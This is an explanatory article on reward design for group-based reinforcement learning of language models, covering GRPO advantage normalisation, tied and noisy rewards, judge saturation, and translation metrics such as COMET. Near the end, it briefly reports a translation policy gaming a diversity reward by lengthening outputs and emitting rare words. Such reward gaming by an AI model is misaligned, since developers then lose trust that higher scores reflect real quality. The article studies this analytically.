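# Correctness, Graded and Ranked Rewards for Open-Ended Generation in Group-Based Reinforcement Learning

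## How group-based reinforcement learning turns rewards into updates

Group-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, an evaluator scores each one, and a training rule makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The approach spread through mathematics and programming, where a simple program can check whether an answer is right. Researchers now apply it to translation, fiction, advice and other work with no single right answer, where scoring is the hard part. A pass-or-fail score does not distinguish between four acceptable translations of unequal quality, and a finer score helps only if it measures the differences correctly.

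Group-based reinforcement learning is part of post-training, which developers do after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides post-training into instruction fine-tuning (which teaches the model a question-and-answer format), preference fine-tuning (which adjusts it to human preferences), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model being trained is called the policy, a complete answer sampled from it is a rollout, and the G rollouts for one prompt form a group. Sampling is random, so the rollouts in a group differ, and the method learns only from those differences.

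### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, compares the reward with the output of a second network, the value function, which estimates the expected reward at every token (a word or piece of a word). That network is typically about as large as the policy, so running it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train because the reward usually arrives only at the last token. GRPO removes the value function and uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

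For each prompt, one step goes like this:

1. The policy writes G answers. Common values of G are 8 and 16; the *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64.
2. An evaluator gives each answer a reward, r₁ to r_G.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean.
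5. The optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters. It raises the probability of every token in a rollout whose result is positive and lowers the probability of every token in a rollout whose result is negative, more strongly the further the result lies from zero.

The number that comes out of the fourth operation is the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

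Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further in the favoured direction once it has moved a set fraction from its value at sampling time. The KL penalty lowers the training objective more the further the policy drifts from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training.

Under this formula, the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so unless all the rewards are equal, the update pushes the probability of some rollouts up and of others down. All the tokens of a rollout share one advantage, so the update penalizes a good sentence in a poor translation along with the rest. If all the rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, however much the answers differ.

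### Dropping the division

Subtracting the group mean is uncontroversial, but dividing by the standard deviation is disputed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") that keeps the subtraction and drops the division. If seven of eight answers in a group pass, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples every deviation from the mean. If four pass, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the division only doubles them. Prompts that are very easy or very hard for the policy therefore gain weight relative to those it passes about half the time. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias.

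*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact update for rewards of 1 and 0. Under GRPO, its size is the standard deviation multiplied by the contrast between the passing and failing answers. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. For an equal contrast, the evenly split group therefore moves the policy most under either rule, though its lead is smaller under GRPO. The seven-to-one group has 66% of the even group's weight under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore goes too far in claiming that nearly decided prompts dominate and contested ones have little effect.

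The narrowing may do harm. Lambert points out that a group with one success among many failures may come from a hard problem, the kind from which the policy has most to learn, and Dr. GRPO gives such groups less weight. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the variants in a small test on school mathematics, using a one-billion-parameter model. After 80 training steps, Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard rule. Its average lead was smaller than the difference between its two runs, and the test was too short to settle much.

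Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss accounts for length. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each rollout, so a long incorrect answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, and the policy can drift towards longer incorrect answers. Liu and colleagues divided by a constant instead of the rollout's length, and incorrect answers became substantially shorter.

### What makes a task open-ended

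*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-ended task as one that has no automatic verifier of overall quality, makes several demands that an answer must meet together, and admits many valid answers. Translation is an example, because a sentence has many good renderings, each must be both faithful and fluent, and no program can certify the result. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) adds that an answer can meet part of a request and miss the rest, so a single verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" lumps together different kinds of failure.

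*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Chatterji and colleagues that open-ended generation accounts for 56.4% of real-world language model use.

### The evaluators

The simplest evaluator is a rule-based check. In the Dr. GRPO experiments, a program gave a reward of 1 if the rollout contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the equivalent check is running tests. Such a rule stays valid however the policy's writing changes, so Liu and colleagues left out the KL penalty. The penalty is more useful with a learned evaluator because it keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the evaluator scores accurately.

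Translation researchers also use learned metrics, which are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. BLEURT compares a translation with a human reference. COMET also uses the source sentence, and a variant called CometKiwi needs no reference, so it can score a translation when no human one exists. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of rewards for machine translation, used BLEURT to assess its finished translation models and tested CometKiwi as one of several possible evaluators for training.

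A reward model is a more general tool. Its developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better answer in each pair, and train a network to give the better one a higher score. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which turns a difference in scores into a probability that a rater prefers answer i to answer j:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

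Under this model, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Adding ten points to every score would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. It would not change GRPO's updates either, because subtracting the group's mean removes any constant that the whole group shares. The size of a gap reflects how reliably raters prefer one answer, which may not match how much better that answer is. For example, raters may agree almost unanimously that an answer with a trivial slip is worse than one without it.

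The last type of evaluator is the judge, a language model instructed to assess answers, often with a rubric (a list of written criteria). In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Other judges write their own criteria. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to classify each prompt as conversational or reasoning before choosing between two answers. For a conversational prompt, it writes a weighted rubric and compares the answers against it, and for a reasoning problem, it first works out its own solution.

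It is unclear whether judges are more accurate than conventional reward models. Lambert reports that judges tend to trail on benchmarks designed for reward models. But Chen and colleagues' best judge averaged 81.5 across three such benchmarks, compared with 78.8 for the strongest conventional reward model in their comparison. Training may explain the difference, because they used reinforcement learning to train an existing reasoning model to judge, while many other judges are general models given a prompt.

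### Two questions inside "scalar versus ranked"

Papers often contrast "scalar" rewards with "ranked" ones. The contrast runs together two choices that a developer can make separately.

One choice is how finely the reward distinguishes between rollouts. A binary reward has two levels, a graded score has many, and a ranked reward depends only on a rollout's rank within its group. This choice remains even when the criteria are fixed. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied several scoring methods to the same answers, including a continuous score, a checklist and deductions for particular flaws, and got differently shaped reward distributions. According to the paper, continuous scores tend to bunch together, checklists tend to give a sparse signal, and deductions can be too harsh.

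The other choice is how many rollouts the evaluator receives at once. It receives one in independent scoring (papers say "pointwise"), two in pairwise judging, and the whole group in joint ranking ("listwise").

A judge can read answers separately or together, and either method can produce scores or a ranking. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes a judge that scores each answer alone, for example from 1 to 10; a program then ranks the answers by score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built a judge that can read several answers together and give each its own score from 1 to 10. The evaluator that Yang and colleagues trained reads all the candidate translations, writes a comparison, ranks them, and then gives each a score that agrees with the ranking.

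A ranked reward must also become a scalar, since the advantage formula accepts only numbers. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, uses a simple conversion in which the judge orders four answers from best to worst and the program then assigns them 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Keeping the choices separate matters when explaining a gain. *MatrixReward* (2026) offers a rare direct comparison. Its method builds a matrix of judgements, with rollouts on one axis and rubric criteria on the other, and computes each reward from it. The trained model averaged 63.02 over four benchmarks when the judge compared rollouts in pairs, and 57.86 when the judge scored each rollout alone and the same kind of computation followed. The lower average was still 1.77 points above the best of the ordinary independent-scoring methods. So in this experiment most of the improvement came from letting the judge compare rollouts,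 and a smaller part came from the reward computation. This is one team's test of its own method, and the proportions could easily differ elsewhere.

A developer can always convert graded scores into a ranking later, but not a ranking back into graded scores. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that two rubric scores determine which answer wins, but the preference alone does not show which criteria either answer met.

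### Four translations, four rewards

Suppose the policy translates a sentence four times, and the true quality of the translations is 95, 90, 85 and 40 out of 100. The first three are good and the fourth is bad. The table shows the advantage of each translation under four possible rewards.

| True quality | Pass/fail check | Judge that gives all four 90 | Accurate scores | Evenly spaced ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
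| 95 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| 90 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 85 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.34 | −0.45 |
| 40 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.71 | −1.34 |

To take the accurate scores as an example, the mean is 77.5 and the standard deviation 21.9, so the best translation gets (95 − 77.5) / 21.9 = 0.80. (The standard deviation here divides by G. Some software divides by G − 1, which shrinks all the advantages of a group by the same factor.)

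The pass/fail check gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. It pushes the bad translation down almost exactly as much as accurate scores would, so it would work very well if the only aim were to get rid of bad translations. But it pushes the other three up equally, so the policy doesn't learn to prefer the best of them. The judge that gives everything 90 does worse, because it doesn't push down even the bad translation. The next section covers measurements of how often real evaluators produce ties like these.

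Evenly spaced ranks, with rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, separate the top three translations by wide margins, but they have two drawbacks. The translation worth 85 receives a negative advantage and becomes less likely, even though it is well above the group's average quality. The gap in advantage between the third and last translations is also too small, at 0.89 instead of the 2.05 that accurate scores would give. This is because the ranks don't reflect that the drop from 85 to 40 is nine times the drop from 90 to 85.

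*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first of these problems in mathematics, where a correct solution can receive a negative advantage just because it ranks low in a strong group. The method limits the penalty on any answer that a checker has passed. Translation has no such checker, so the method does not transfer directly.

Accurate scores can have the same problem. If a translation worth 80 replaces the bad one, the group's scores are 95, 90, 85 and 80. The mean rises to 87.5, which puts the third translation below average, and the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as those from ranks. Unlike in the original group, 85 really is below average here, so a rule that aims to raise average quality has grounds for pushing it down.

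A group scored 95, 94, 93 and 92 gets the same four advantages as the group with five-point gaps, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in gap size. Yet a one-point gap may be only noise in the judge's scores. Dr. GRPO preserves the difference. The best translation is 7.5 points above the mean in the group with five-point gaps and 1.5 points above it in the other, and its advantage is proportionally larger in the first. Dr. GRPO cannot do this with ranked rewards, because ranking discards the size of the gaps before advantages are computed.

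## Where binary and independent scores stop separating candidates

GRPO learns only from the differences between the rewards in a group, so the evaluator needs to get those differences right. It can get them wrong in three ways: it may give equal rewards to rollouts of unequal quality (a tie), unequal rewards to rollouts of equal or nearly equal quality (noise), or a higher reward to the worse rollout (an inversion).

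These errors affect training differently. If a whole group ties, the rewards produce no gradient and the compute spent on that group is wasted. Noise produces gradients in random directions. Over many prompts these gradients largely cancel, but they make learning slower and less steady. An inversion produces a gradient in the wrong direction. If the evaluator makes the same mistake on every similar prompt, the errors accumulate and the policy learns the flaw that the evaluator rewards.

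### How often a whole group agrees

For a binary reward, the chance of a tie follows from the pass rate. Suppose the policy passes the check on a given prompt with probability p, and its G rollouts are independent. All of them pass with probability p multiplied by itself G times, and all of them fail with probability 1 − p multiplied by itself G times. Both cannot happen at once, so the chance that the group agrees is the sum:

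$$P(\text{all rewards equal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, the chance that all of them get the same binary score is 0.8% for a prompt that the policy passes half the time and 43% for one that it passes 90% of the time. The chance is also 43% at a pass rate of 10%, since a group in which every rollout fails is as uninformative as one in which every rollout passes.

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
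|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 75% | 32% | 10% | 1% | about 0 |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| Big-Math problems | 59% | 44% | 32% | 17% |

The last row comes from Bay and Yearick, who applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with a record of how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They also drew groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts. All eight attempts had the same outcome in 43% of those groups, which is close to the formula's prediction. The model solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never, and Bay and Yearick conclude that no group size would help with these. That conclusion is too strong. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so more sampling would produce an occasional success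 on some of these problems.

Putting an average pass rate into the formula overestimates the share of informative groups when pass rates differ between prompts. If a policy passes half of its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its average is 50%, but all scores match in 43% of its groups of eight, not the 0.8% the formula gives for that average. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* puts the share of informative groups at 80% for a model with an average pass rate of 18.3%. The formula gives the same figure for that average, so the true share was probably lower.

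Ties also become more common as a policy improves. *EP-GRPO* (2026) logged 16,882 steps of a standard run on competition mathematics with eight rollouts per prompt, and 59% of them had no variation in reward. The share rose from 54% early in the run to 62% late. Niu and colleagues likewise found that the share of prompts with mixed outcomes fell below 40% late in training, though the decline depended on the difficulty of the data. On medium problems, the share fell from about 60% to about 40%. On easy problems, it was low from the start because the policy already passed nearly everything, and on hard problems it stayed roughly flat because newly solvable prompts replaced mastered ones. Ties can be even more common when a policy fails. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training,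 when the policy's pass rate had collapsed.

A competent translation model produces mostly tied groups from the start of training, whereas a mathematics policy does so only after it has improved. If 99% of the model's translations are acceptable, a check for acceptability gives every translation the same score in 92% of groups of eight.

A tied group may still move the policy a little if the training objective includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems that a small model had solved in all 512 attempts or in none. The KL penalty dominated the update on these problems, so training on them mainly kept the policy close to its starting point.

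How much ties reduce final performance is harder to determine. In experiments by Niu and colleagues, ordinary GRPO averaged 54.1 on eight mathematics benchmarks with groups of 4, 54.3 with groups of 8 and 55.4 with groups of 16. They attribute the improvement to fewer ties, but larger groups also provide more rollouts and a steadier baseline.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) compared binary and graded rewards on a 0.8-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with five rollouts per question. The binary reward gave credit only for an exact match with the reference answer, while two graded rewards gave partial credit for overlapping words. Within the first 180 steps, the exact-match rate rose from 9.2% before training to an average of 27.1% with the binary reward, and to 30.5% and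 30.7% with the graded rewards. The binary reward had the lowest exact-match rate with all three random seeds, even though it rewarded only exact matches.

Jayadas and colleagues suspect that ties were the cause, because such a small model rarely matches the reference exactly and most groups would score all zeros. But they did not log the variation within groups, and one of the binary runs largely caught up with longer training. They also chose each run's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks they reported, which could account for the smaller gaps. Binary rewards may also lead to more unfinished rollouts, since a near miss and an unfinished answer both earn zero. On questions that need several searches, the policy trained on the binary reward failed to finish 22.8% of its rollouts, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for the other two policies.

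### Throwing away the groups that agree

*DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models, handles ties with a filter called dynamic sampling. It samples answers to more prompts than it needs, discards every group whose rollouts all passed or all failed, and continues until it has a full batch of mixed groups. Without the filter, each batch contains fewer informative prompts as the policy improves, which makes the gradient noisier.

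The filter saves updates but not sampling. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that the policy must generate every answer in a group before the checker can find that they all score the same. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each reduced to a single pass rate, and found that the filter improved the hardest prompts fastest but needed 3.5 times as much sampling. *DAPO* argues, however, that a few very long rollouts usually determine how long a batch takes, so extra prompts add little waiting time. Its own run reached the same performance sooner with the filter than without it.

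*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found less benefit from the filter. Accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the filter held back further improvement. The paper's explanation is that filtering can remove the correct answers to a prompt and leave only the inferior ones. But the published rule keeps or drops each group as a whole, so something else must be the cause unless the implementation differed.

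*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises a better objection to the filter. When every prompt gets the same group size, very hard and very easy prompts usually drop out, and training concentrates on a narrow range of medium difficulty. The discarded groups carried no signal, but a few more attempts at a hard prompt might have produced a success, and the extra sampling goes to other prompts instead. *Reinforce-Ada* therefore gives harder prompts more rollouts.

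Neither approach can rank answers that all pass. If four acceptable translations are worth 95, 90, 85 and 80, a pass/fail check gives each a 1, and the filter discards the group despite the 15-point gap between best and worst. In the groups that the filter keeps, the passing answers still all get the same advantage.

### When a judge gives everything top marks

Judges that score each answer alone give the top mark very often, so candidates can tie even when marked out of 10 instead of pass/fail. Yang and colleagues measured this with two strong 2025 models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on seven sets of translations. Five sets were between Chinese and English, including a challenge set full of idioms, slang and specialist terms, and the other two were from English into German and Russian. Each judge scored every translation both alone and alongside the other candidates for the same sentence.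 The table shows the saturation rate, the share of translations that received the highest mark allowed, as a range over the seven sets.

| Judge | Scoring each translation alone | Comparing the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19–47% | 3–13% |

In the sets with human ratings, Yang and colleagues made sure each group included the translations with the highest and lowest human scores, so the high rates for independent scoring are not simply due to uniformly excellent translations.

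The saturation rate measures how often a judge gives full marks, which is different from how often candidates tie. A judge that gives a 10 to the best of four translations and lower marks to the rest has a saturation rate of 25% and no tie at the top, so Gemini's 22–40% when comparing may not be far from the minimum for a judge that always gives the best candidate full marks. The formula for binary rewards corresponds to the share of groups in which all the marks are equal, but Yang and colleagues report only saturation rates and average scores. A judge told to rank will also tend to find differences whether or not they matter, so a lower saturation rate doesn't by itself show better judgement.

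Two of their examples show how much the ties can differ in seriousness. In the first, Gemini scored three translations of a headline, which reported the United Nations' view that democracy in Afghanistan depends on women's political "status", "role" and "clout" respectively. It gave all three a 10 when it scored each alone, but 10, 9 and 8 when it compared them, on the grounds that "status" was the most precise and "clout" too informal for the subject. This is a fine point of style, and a reasonable editor might rate "role" as highly as "status".

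In the second example, one translation is plainly wrong. A Chinese shop notice offers a "seven-five discount" (七五折), meaning customers pay 75% of the price. One translation says "25% off" and the other "75% off". DeepSeek-R1 gave both a 10 when it scored them separately, since "75% off" is fluent and plausible. When it scored them side by side, where the numbers conflict, it gave the wrong one a 1. If the independent scores were the reward, training would not discourage the error. In a larger group it could even reinforce it, because a wrong translation with a 10 would score higher than a correct but clumsy one with an 8.

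Independent scoring can also rank candidates in the wrong order. Yang and colleagues show two Chinese translations of a sentence about bar code printers, one with invented content and an unidiomatic phrase, the other accurate but stiff. Gemini gave the flawed translation 5 and the accurate one 4 when it scored them separately, but 2 and 8 when it compared them. In a group of two, the one-point mistake would give the flawed translation an advantage of +1 and the accurate one −1. Yang and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

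Yang and colleagues argue that any inversion misleads the policy, but some inversions do much more damage than others. Suppose the judge scores the earlier translations, worth 95, 90, 85 and 40, accurately except for one swap. If it swaps the scores of the best two, their advantages change from 0.80 and 0.57 to 0.57 and 0.80. Both are still positive, and the policy still moves away from the bad translation. If it swaps the scores of the last two, the translation worth 40 gets an advantage of +0.34 and the one worth 85 gets −1.71.

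Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a judge, does not distinguish wrong preferences from ties. Yang and colleagues count a tied pair as an error whenever the reference ranks one translation higher. On the challenge set, where each pair contains an expert's translation and a machine's, DeepSeek-R1 scored the expert's higher in 47% of pairs when it scored each translation independently, and Gemini did so in 51%. Random scoring got 45%. A judge could get such a result by preferring the machine's translation in about half the pairs, or by giving both translations a 10 in about half. Used as a reward, the first judge would often train the policy in the wrong direction, while the second would often not train it.

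### Small gaps and full-size updates

Breaking a tie helps only if the new difference is real, because standard GRPO enlarges small differences. Suppose a group has two rollouts with rewards of 0.901 and 0.899. The mean is 0.900 and the standard deviation is 0.001, so the advantages are

$$\frac{0.901 - 0.900}{0.001} = +1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.899 - 0.900}{0.001} = -1$$

Rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same result. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. In larger groups, only the relative sizes of the gaps matter. Gemini's marks of 10, 9 and 8 for "status", "role" and "clout" therefore have the same effect as marks of 10, 5 and 0, and a minor wording flaw moves the policy as far as a serious mistranslation.

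*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a case from the training of AI agents in which the reward included a bonus for predicting what the agent would observe next, multiplied by a coefficient meant to keep it small. Dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the coefficient, and the bonus produced advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. Advantages this large were possible because the program pooled up to 200 steps to compute the standard deviation. A single outlier's advantage can reach about 14 in a pool of that size, compared with 1.5 in a group of four.

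*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes the problem precise by treating each reward as the sum of true quality and a random error. If the true qualities in a group have variance Var(f) and the errors have variance τ², the share of the variation that reflects quality is about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$$

If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, quality accounts for 89% of the variation in its scores for translations worth 95, 90, 85 and 80, but only 24% for translations worth 95, 94, 93 and 92. After the scores are divided by their group's standard deviation, the second group still affects the policy update as strongly as the first, although about three quarters of its variation is error. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result: for a fixed amount of noise, the minimum error in the estimated gradient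 is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

Dr. GRPO drops the division, so small gaps between scores stay small. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* tested this change on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a preference-trained reward model. The win rate rose from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, though the error ranges of the two Arena-Hard figures overlap slightly. The change made little difference on mathematics with an exact binary reward, as one would expect if noise explained the other gains.

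Dropping the division by the group's standard deviation is not always safe. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. On average over five runs, 76% of outputs had the right format with the division, and none did without it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) credits the division with steadier training because it evens out the size of the advantages across prompts. It also notes that the interaction between reward noise and group-based updates remains little studied.

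### The scale of reward-model scores

The division also protects against the arbitrary scale of preference-trained reward models. Their training determines only the score differences between answers to the same prompt, so a score of 2 may mean a good answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another. Subtracting the group's mean corrects for this, but the spread of the scores still has no fixed limits, and two reward models that rank every pair of answers the same way may space the answers very differently.

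Niu and colleagues go further and argue that training drives the scores apart without limit. For a pair in which raters preferred the first answer, let δ be the first score minus the second, and σ(δ) the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to that preference. The training loss is −log σ(δ), and its slope is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \delta} = \sigma(\delta) - 1$$

The slope is negative for every finite gap, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. They conclude that the scores must grow indefinitely.

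The derivation is right, but the conclusion is too strong. The slope is −0.5 when the scores are equal, −0.12 at a gap of 2, −0.007 at a gap of 5 and −0.00005 at a gap of 10. The pressure therefore fades quickly, and a training run of ordinary length will not push the scores very far beyond the point where it becomes negligible. The argument also assumes that raters never disagree, because only unanimous preferences push the scores apart forever. If 90% of raters prefer the first answer, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, and training shrinks any larger gap. At 99% agreement, the loss is lowest at a gap of 4.6.

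A single extreme score can distort the advantages in standard GRPO, although a wide spread alone does no harm because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the last reward is 40, the advantages become −0.64, −0.58, −0.52 and 1.73, so the second-best rollout now counts as below average and the three lower ones are nearly indistinguishable. This is the soundest part of Niu and colleagues' case for replacing scores with ranks, but they do not report how often one extreme score dominates a group.

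A developer who drops the division by the standard deviation to limit noise therefore has to handle scale another way. Without it, a reward model whose scores spread twice as widely produces advantages twice as large, even if only the units differ. Yang and colleagues dropped the division when they trained their own judge, and when they trained their translation model they scaled all rewards to between 0 and 0.1 to keep the updates small. This rescaling is straightforward for marks out of 10 but harder for raw reward-model scores, which have no maximum to divide by.

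## Graded scores from metrics, reward models and rubrics

A developer whose evaluator produces ties or inversions can keep scoring rollouts one at a time and look for a better score. Unlike a ranking, a graded score preserves the size of the gaps between rollouts. It also lets the developer track progress, because the average score of a batch rises as the policy improves, while the average rank within a group never changes. But it is hard to find a score that separates rollouts of similar quality and still measures quality after the policy has trained against it for thousands of steps.

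### Translation metrics

COMET passes the source sentence, the translation and a human reference through a pretrained multilingual network, which turns each into a vector. A small network trained to match human ratings then converts the vectors into one score, usually between 0 and 1. CometKiwi does the same without the reference, a task called quality estimation.

Several 2025 systems used such scores in GRPO. R1-T1, by He and colleagues, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to reason before translating and used COMET to reward its translations. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) combined a metric with a check on the output format. The choice of metric strongly affected what the policy learned, and the gains came mainly from reinforcement learning, not from longer reasoning. In *SSR-Zero* (2025), the policy scored its own translations. Its scores worked better as rewards than those of an external judge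 of the same size, but slightly worse than those of COMET or CometKiwi. The best model combined the policy's own scores with COMET's.

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, applied the idea to much smaller models, the 600-million- and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of the dedicated translation model NLLB-200. Training took about 1,000 English sentences and no human translations. The reward for a translation y of a sentence x was the average of two scores:

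$$r(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos\big(e(x), e(y)\big) + \mathrm{CometKiwi}(x, y)\right]$$

Here e is LaBSE, a network that gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, even in different languages. The cosine measures how closely two vectors align. The LaBSE term lowers the reward of a fluent translation that departs from the source's meaning. The two scores correlated at 0.53 over 5,060 translations, so they are not redundant.

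The larger model's chrF++ scores rose in all 13 target languages. This metric, which was not used in the reward, measures overlap with a human translation on a 100-point scale. The gains ranged from 0.12 points for Yoruba to 5.03 for Traditional Chinese, and most were too small for readers to notice. Annotators also compared the smaller model's translations from before and after training, judging 50 pairs in each of four languages. They preferred the trained model in 68% of the Traditional Chinese pairs and the original in 8%, but had no significant preference in Turkish, Bengali or Polish.

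Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that gains tend to be largest where the model starts out weakest, but their own figures point the other way. Traditional Chinese fits the pattern, though its low starting score partly reflects a known defect: NLLB-200 confuses the two Chinese scripts. Across the other 12 languages, the correlation between starting score and gain is +0.67, so languages that the model already translated well tended to gain more. (Scores in different languages and scripts are hard to compare, so this is weak evidence too.)

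Before training, they also checked whether the reward could rank six versions of the same sentence, built to run from good to bad. It did so very well in every language and best in Arabic, yet the smaller model gained only 0.1 points in that language. Real rollouts differ much less in quality than a set built to span the whole range, so passing this test doesn't show that a metric can guide training.

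In a 10,000-step run on Tibetan, the rewards within each group converged and chrF++ fell below 2. According to the study, the score fell because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turned small reward differences into large updates. The program added 0.0001 to the standard deviation to prevent this, but a constant that small does little until the rewards are almost identical. An earlier checkpoint was fine, so developers who use this kind of reward need to test the policy regularly and stop training before it degrades.

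### Adding diversity to a translation reward

Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, addressed a weakness of literary translation, where models tend to fall back on safe vocabulary. They trained Qwen3-14B on human translations of books between English and both Turkish and German, then continued with GRPO on 5,000 new sentences. The reward had four parts:

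$$R = 0.3\,\mathrm{BLEU} + 0.4\,\mathrm{COMET} + 0.2\,D + 0.1\,L$$

BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with the reference. D rewards diversity. In the version that worked best overall, D is 1 minus the average BLEU between a rollout and the others in its group, so a translation that repeats the others' wording gets a low D. L is a length penalty. It is 0 when the translation has as many words as the reference and −0.69 when it has half or twice as many.

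In English-to-Turkish translation, COMET rose from 0.763 after supervised training to 0.805 after GRPO. When Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör replaced the diversity term D with a constant zero and trained again, COMET and the other learned metrics barely changed, so the gains in quality came from the rest of the reward. In German-to-English translation, D raised MTLD, a measure of vocabulary variety, from 113.7 to 127.1 and lowered BLEU slightly, from 28.45 to 27.62.

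The variety figures for Turkish look more dramatic but are erratic. MTLD was 1,086 with a diversity weight of 0.2, 182 with 0.3 and 958 with 0.6. The other weights also changed, but a measure that varies this much over single runs can't support a precise claim. Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör did not use human raters either. The German-to-English model's results are less encouraging on CometKiwi, which was not part of the reward. Its CometKiwi score fell from 0.802 to 0.756 during supervised training and recovered only to 0.791 with GRPO. BLEURT did rise above its starting level, from 0.637 to 0.656.

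The policy also exploited the diversity term. In early experiments it produced longer translations, which contain more distinct word sequences, so the reward has a length penalty. With the diversity weight at 0.6, the policy produced words that appeared in few other rollouts, and English-to-Turkish BLEU fell from 9.04 to 3.34.

### A learned scorer for long answers

BLEU and similar overlap metrics rely on the assumption that a good answer resembles the reference, which is reasonable for a one-sentence translation but poor for an essay or an explanation. ROUGE-L, for example, measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, and that sequence may be very short for two good explanations of the same thing.

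*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefBERT, a small scorer trained to replace such metrics. It takes a reference answer followed by the policy's answer and returns a score between 0 and 1. Its 19,000 training examples had quality ratings from 1 to 5, which Li and colleagues describe as human ratings. They rescaled each rating s to (s − 1)/4 and trained PrefBERT to minimise the squared difference between its score and the rescaled rating. PrefBERT has 150 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the preference-trained reward model they compared it with.

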